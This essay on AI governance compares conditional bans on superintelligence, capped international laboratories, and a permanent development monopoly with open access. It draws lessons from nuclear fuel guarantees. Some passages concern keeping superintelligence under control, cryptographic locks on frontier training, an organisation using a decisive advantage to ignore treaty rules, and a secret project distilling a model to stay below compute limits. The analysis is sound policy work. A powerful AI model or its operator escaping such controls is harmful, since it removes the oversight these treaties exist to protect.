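The main advocates of prohibition do not want it to be permanent. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

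MIRI's position is also conditional. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* opposes creating superintelligence "under present conditions", and Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI. They would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent, though they do not ask supporters of a ban to agree.

Aguirre leaves the choice to later generations. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes letting an agency raise the compute limit if it had something like provable guarantees of safety. People might then build a controllable AGI, or even decide that machines would run the world better than people do and would treat them well.

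| Position | What it would forbid | What could lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support, at a minimum |
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP | Trusted alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored project |
| Aguirre | Superintelligence, and AGI that nobody can show to be safe | Near-proof of safety, followed by a worldwide decision |

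The statement's two conditions must be met before the ban is lifted, but meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift it. The statement also does not specify who would judge the consensus or who could build superintelligence afterwards. If Aguirre is right that people cannot control a superintelligence, the first condition can never be met and the prohibition would be permanent in practice. His essay leaves open another way to end it, in which people knowingly hand over control, but that would not satisfy the first condition, which requires control.

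A permanent prohibition, like a permanent monopoly, is therefore mostly something that could happen by default. An organisation with a permanent monopoly might keep increasing its lead and power, while a permanent prohibition, if it held, would leave nobody with a system above the limit.

### Starting with a prohibition

Several designs use the two regimes one after the other. In a 2024 post on dw2, Wood compares four choices: urging many developers to be careful, allowing only one, banning the specific steps that might lead to superintelligence, and pausing all improvements to general AI. He would start with the ban on specific steps. If researchers learned to predict a system's abilities before switching it on, the world could move to a single developer. If that research went badly, the world could pause all improvements to general AI.

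Wood considers the objection that a ban cannot last, so a carefully chosen team should build superintelligence before a reckless one does. He replies that monitoring, much of it done by narrow AI, could improve as fast as the technology spreads, and that fewer people would want to break the ban once they understood the danger and saw how much they could gain from safer systems. He may be too optimistic about monitoring, since the agreement by Scher and colleagues needs restrictions on research because methods would otherwise improve faster than monitoring could.

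There is a simpler reason to start with a prohibition. Governments can turn a prohibition into a monopoly at any time by founding a laboratory, but returning to a prohibition is much harder once the laboratory has trained a dangerous model that someone might copy. The drawback is that researchers gain less experience with advanced systems. Critics of a pause point out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. Under a prohibition today, researchers would be far better off than they were then, because they could keep studying existing models.

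The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, prefers a verified slowdown to either a monopoly or a halt. Under its plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. This would preserve the variety that a monopoly removes, but inspectors would have to judge the pace and safety of every permitted project, and a country that withdrew would already have a frontier laboratory.

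### A monopoly with a ceiling

A monopoly could also begin immediately but stop short of superintelligence, as *A Narrow Path* appears to intend for its GUARD laboratory. Aguirre endorses that plan, although he thinks it would take even more political will than his own. He therefore objects to building systems that nobody can control, not to a single international developer as such.

The value of this design depends on whether AI systems can be more capable than today's, useful for safety research and still controllable. Supporters of a controlled slowdown think such systems probably exist, and want to use them quickly because agreements may not last. In war games some of them ran, agreements often broke down. Supporters of a halt expect that any AI able to solve the hardest safety problems would already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, a laboratory below the ceiling would produce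 medicines and software but not the alignment methods needed to raise the ceiling.

A laboratory that worked just below the ceiling would also have almost everything it needed to exceed it. Under chip controls like Aguirre's, each chip could require a new digital licence after a set number of operations, and each licence could require signatures from several governments. The laboratory could not then finish a forbidden training run on those chips with only its director's approval. This would work only if the governments kept their signing keys separate from the laboratory and at least one government whose signature was essential was willing to refuse.

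## A permanent development monopoly with open access to AI services

Even a laboratory that stayed below a ceiling would build models that hospitals, companies and ministries around the world wanted to use. That suggests a compromise in which one international body would permanently hold the exclusive right to develop frontier AI but would have to let everyone use what it built. Few people want to train a frontier model, just as few want to run a power station when electricity is cheap and reliable. No published proposal offers exactly this arrangement, but some contain parts of it.

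### Use, weights, profits and votes

An organisation can share its AI by letting people use a model through a hosted service, handing over the weights, paying out a share of the profits, or giving outsiders a vote. The organisation can change a hosted model or refuse a customer at any time. A country with the weights and enough chips can run the model, or train it further, without anyone's permission, so a development monopoly would have good reason to keep the weights to itself. Profits can compensate a country for what it gives up, but they don't keep a hospital's software running if the country loses access to the model. Outsiders with a large enough share of the vote can influence all of these decisions.

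Hausenloy and colleagues would share MAGIC's benefits among the countries that sign its treaty, which they want open to every country. Once the laboratory had checked that its first scientific results were safe, it could share them with every member at almost no extra cost. The proposal doesn't specify whether members would hold the weights of later, general-purpose systems or use a hosted service. It calls for members to divide the economic gains equitably but gives no formula.

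Forethought's plan offers outsiders more. A non-member could keep its "good standing" by respecting the training limit and attacking no member. In return, it would get paid access to AI services, part of the profits, the right to trade in products developed by AI, and a promise that nobody would use the organisation's AI to violate its sovereignty. The plan's summary calls the access "cheap", but the treaty text has no rule on prices.

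| Who | Use of models | Weights | Profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's members | Expected, terms open | Not specified | Equitable share, no formula | Some influence, no rules |
| Countries outside MAGIC | Nothing promised | None | None | None |
| Forethought: founding members | Yes | An encrypted part each | In proportion to investment | In proportion to equity |
| Forethought: other member countries | Yes | None | In proportion to investment | In proportion to equity |
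| Forethought: non-members in good standing | Paid access to chosen models | None | Part of a reserved 10% | Very few, if any |
| Forethought: countries not in good standing | None | None | None | None |

The reserved equity would give outsiders money but hardly any power. If every country were in good standing, a country with 50 million people would hold about 0.06% of the equity. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get board seats.

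### Sharing ownership instead

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives the example of a public company based in the United States that develops AGI and whose shares are bought by people and governments all over the world. Ordinary shares carry one vote, and others carry 10 or 1,000. The company might sell the shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Even rival governments could invest, up to perhaps 20% for any one country.

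He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two on the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, towards 1, when one person owns everything. He puts worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and the American project at 0.96. But he doesn't account for the different classes of share, which can carry different numbers of votes. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes.

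The plan could work with or without a monopoly. In one version, several companies compete, much as they do now, and customers refused by one company can try another. In another, the American government licenses a single company and presses other countries to ban its rivals, which would amount to a monopoly with foreign shareholders. Bostrom does not favor either version, and he intends the plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

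Shareholders might not be able to use the AI they partly own. Bostrom expects that the host government may restrict foreign sales of advanced AI for military reasons. A Brazilian pension fund could then collect dividends from models that Brazilian hospitals were not allowed to use.

### Turning access into a right

Customers could rely on a sole supplier only if the treaty limited what the supplier could do to them. The treaty could begin with a duty not to discriminate, requiring the supplier to give every customer who accepted the published terms the same models, on the same day and at the same speed. The duty would have to cover quality as well as access, because a supplier can punish a country without cutting it off, by giving it slower answers or older models.

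A rule on prices is harder to write because training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. Prices that covered only running costs would leave training unfunded, but a uniform price high enough to cover both might exclude poor countries. Under the treaty, customers could instead pay only for running costs, and countries could split the cost of training in proportion to national income. If training cost $20 billion a year, a country with 0.1% of the world's income would contribute $20 million.

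Servers in several countries would keep the service running if one host government seized a data centre or an undersea cable failed. Forethought would put all the data centres in founding countries, so all other countries would depend on machines abroad. Even a country with a data centre at home could lose the service if the organisation could switch the data centre off remotely.

Bostrom describes a lock that might help, in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centre runs as long as enough messages arrive. He intends it to stop the American government from seizing the company, but a treaty could use the same method to protect customers. If nine governments held keys and messages from any four were enough, the service would stop only if at least six withheld theirs.

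A country threatened with a cut-off would also need notice, a hearing before judges whom the organisation did not choose, and continued service until they ruled, except in an emergency. Forethought's draft provides no appeal. It requires two-thirds of the votes to decide whether a country is in good standing, but doesn't say what happens if a vote falls short. The United States could block such a vote alone, which would protect the country if the vote were to remove its standing, but cut it off if the vote were to confirm it.

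National courts may not be much help to a customer that loses access, because international organisations usually have immunity from them. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped providing email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff. A customer of an AI monopoly could not count on a similar lawsuit unless the treaty allowed it.

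### What nuclear fuel guarantees achieved

Governments have already tried to persuade countries to rely on others for a dangerous technology, uranium enrichment. As in 1946, the problem was that a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If countries trusted foreign suppliers, fewer would want their own plants. Rauf (2015) recounts that in 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for a new approach that would assure supplies. About a dozen proposals followed, which led to four guarantees: reserves in Russia and the United States, a British promise not to interrupt enrichment contracts, and a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that the agency owns.

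The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA says could power a large city for three years. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking. A country can apply only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel anywhere else. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a clean record under it. The board set these criteria in advance, and the agency's director general decides whether a request meets them. These criteria are much clearer than "good standing", and an AI treaty could copy most of them.

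The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank opened in 2019, thirteen years after the first pledge of money. *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, reports that no country had requested any of its fuel. The US Department of Energy likewise stated in a filing that it had never released a reserve of this kind during a disruption. An unused reserve may still reassure people, as unused insurance does. But these guarantees have never had to work in an emergency, so they offer little evidence about how an AI guarantee would perform in one.

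The ordinary market had kept nuclear reactors supplied, and according to the World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, no interruption in fuel supply had ever caused a loss of electricity generation. The association wanted customers to rely first on the market. If a supplier cut them off for political reasons, the other enrichment companies would supply the missing fuel in equal shares. Government stockpiles would be the last resort. Under an AI monopoly, there would be no competitive market and no other companies to step in, so the only protection left would be something like the stockpile.

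A country cannot stockpile a hosted service as it can uranium. The nearest equivalent would be for the organisation to deposit an older model's weights with an independent body, which would run the model for any customer that had wrongly lost access. The model would become dated, but it would still read X-rays just as well. The independent body would need the right to act without the organisation's consent. A similar question arose over the fuel bank, when some supplier countries wanted to approve each transfer of their uranium. Rauf reports that the agency's staff objected because a supplier's veto would have made the guarantee less credible.

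The fuel guarantees also avoided the hardest part of the AI bargain. In 2006 the nuclear industry wanted customers to give up enrichment in return for assured supply. It later dropped the condition because countries considering nuclear power saw it as an attempt to preserve the existing suppliers' monopoly. The World Nuclear Association found that the demand made these countries more inclined to develop the technology themselves, in case the suppliers abused their position. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes a similar change in American policy, and the IAEA's members insisted that the fuel bank would not limit their choices. An exclusive AI developer could not make this concession, because its exclusivity would depend on customers giving up frontier development.

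Iran's experience shows why customers worry. In 1974 the shah lent $1 billion to build Eurodif, a European enrichment plant, in return for the right to buy a tenth of its output. Iran never received any fuel. The Arms Control Association writes that Iran cancelled the agreement after the 1979 revolution because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power, while the Stimson Center writes that the Europeans reneged. According to the Washington Institute, Iranian officials now cite this as proof that they can never rely only on foreign suppliers. The argument is convenient for a government that wants its own enrichment plants, but the agreement did fail when relations between the governments changed, which is when a customer most needs a guarantee.

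### A country that loses its good standing

Suppose a country of 50 million people has never joined Forethought's organisation but has bought its services for ten years. The country's hospitals use the organisation's models to read scans and plan treatment, and its welfare office uses them to process claims. Inspectors then discover that a company there has trained a model above the threshold. The government denies involvement. The draft requires countries to have "verifiably" not broken the limit themselves, so the government may have to prove its innocence. The members vote against the government.

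The hospitals and the welfare office lose the AI service, and the country loses its share of the profits. It can no longer trade in anything related to AI, which after ten years might include most new medicines and machinery. It also loses the promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty, although it may need it more than ever.

Doctors can still read scans, but there are fewer doctors than before, and the younger ones have had less practice. The welfare office used to handle 100,000 claims a week. Without the models, its remaining staff can handle only 20,000, so after twelve weeks it has a backlog of 960,000. Abecassis and colleagues point out that private firms can switch suppliers when they become too dependent, but citizens cannot opt out of public services. Under a monopoly, the firms would have no other supplier to switch to.

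The government could run older open models on its own computers, if it had kept enough chips and engineers. It could ask a friendly country to pass on its access, though that country would risk its own standing. Most likely it would close the offending company, let inspectors in and ask the members to readmit the country. It could also start a secret frontier project. This would probably take too long to help the hospitals, but the country would now have much less to lose by breaking the rules.

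A good treaty would therefore punish violations in steps. It could first bar the guilty company from the AI services, then withhold new models from the country, while letting hospitals and welfare offices keep the models they already had. This exemption would weaken the sanction, because the government could use the money and staff those models saved for other things. But members might find a threat to close every hospital too cruel to carry out, and a government that saw this would not take the threat seriously.

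### Misuse, copying and refusals

Open access would also reach people who want to make weapons or defraud pensioners. Nuclear fuel again offers a partial model for limiting misuse. A country that buys from the fuel bank may use the fuel only in a power reactor, and needs the agency's agreement to enrich it further or pass it on. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a question about how a virus infects cells looks much the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. The organisation would want to know who was asking and why, so it might end up reading the records of hospitals and ministries worldwide. Running the service in a data centre the customer controls would protect those records but also hide misuse.

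Customers could also use the service to build a rival, by training their own model on its answers. Companies already restrict access partly for this reason. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using the service to build competing products. The next month Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not sell, and mentioned this kind of copying as one of its concerns. Losing access did less harm in both cases because OpenAI had its own models and Chinese companies could use DeepSeek's.

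More generous access would make the monopoly harder to keep, because a sole supplier with a duty to serve everyone would be less able to stop others from training their own models on its answers. If a country's hospitals, schools and offices sent 100 million requests a day, a secret project could hide a million of its own among them and collect 365 million answers in a year. Training on a stronger model's answers can take less computing than starting from scratch, so the project might stay below the threshold. The organisation could limit the number of requests or withhold its best models, but that would also give honest customers a worse service.

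The organisation would also decide what its models refused to do. Developers already make such choices. Abecassis and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses. In a competitive market, if one model refuses a request from a historian or a political campaigner, they can try another. If there were only one frontier developer, its refusals would have much the same effect as a worldwide law.

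Under Forethought's two-thirds rule for the model's constitution, most of the world would have almost no say in these refusals. A treaty could limit the organisation to a short, published list of refusals, on subjects such as biological weapons, and let each country decide the rest. But some governments would use that freedom to stop the models from helping journalists or dissidents. The organisation would then have to choose between imposing its own values and enforcing a government's censorship.

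### Which objections remain

Open access is a good answer to the complaint that a permanent monopoly would keep the benefits of AI from most of the world. Combined with a rule on prices, it also makes a sole supplier less likely to overcharge. A country that could never have built frontier AI might be better off than it is today, when foreign companies can refuse to serve it. A government that wants AI only for its hospitals and schools would have less reason to start a secret project.

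However, countries would become more dependent on the service as the models became more useful, because they would let more staff go and a cut-off would do more harm. Users could invent new applications but could not test a different way of building frontier models, so open access would not make the organisation's research mistakes easier to notice. A right to use the models also gives no say to a country that never agreed to the ban.

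Open access also does not limit the organisation's own power, because customers can use only the models it releases. If it sold one generation of models while using a far better one for its own research and planning, every customer could have excellent medical advice and still be unable to resist the organisation. A treaty could require the organisation to disclose its unreleased models and limit how much more capable they may be than the public ones, but an organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might ignore that rule and the treaty's others.

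Rules on access would be easier to enforce under a transitional monopoly. If the organisation overcharged its customers or cut them off unfairly, members could refuse to renew its exclusive right, provided they had kept the means to build an alternative.
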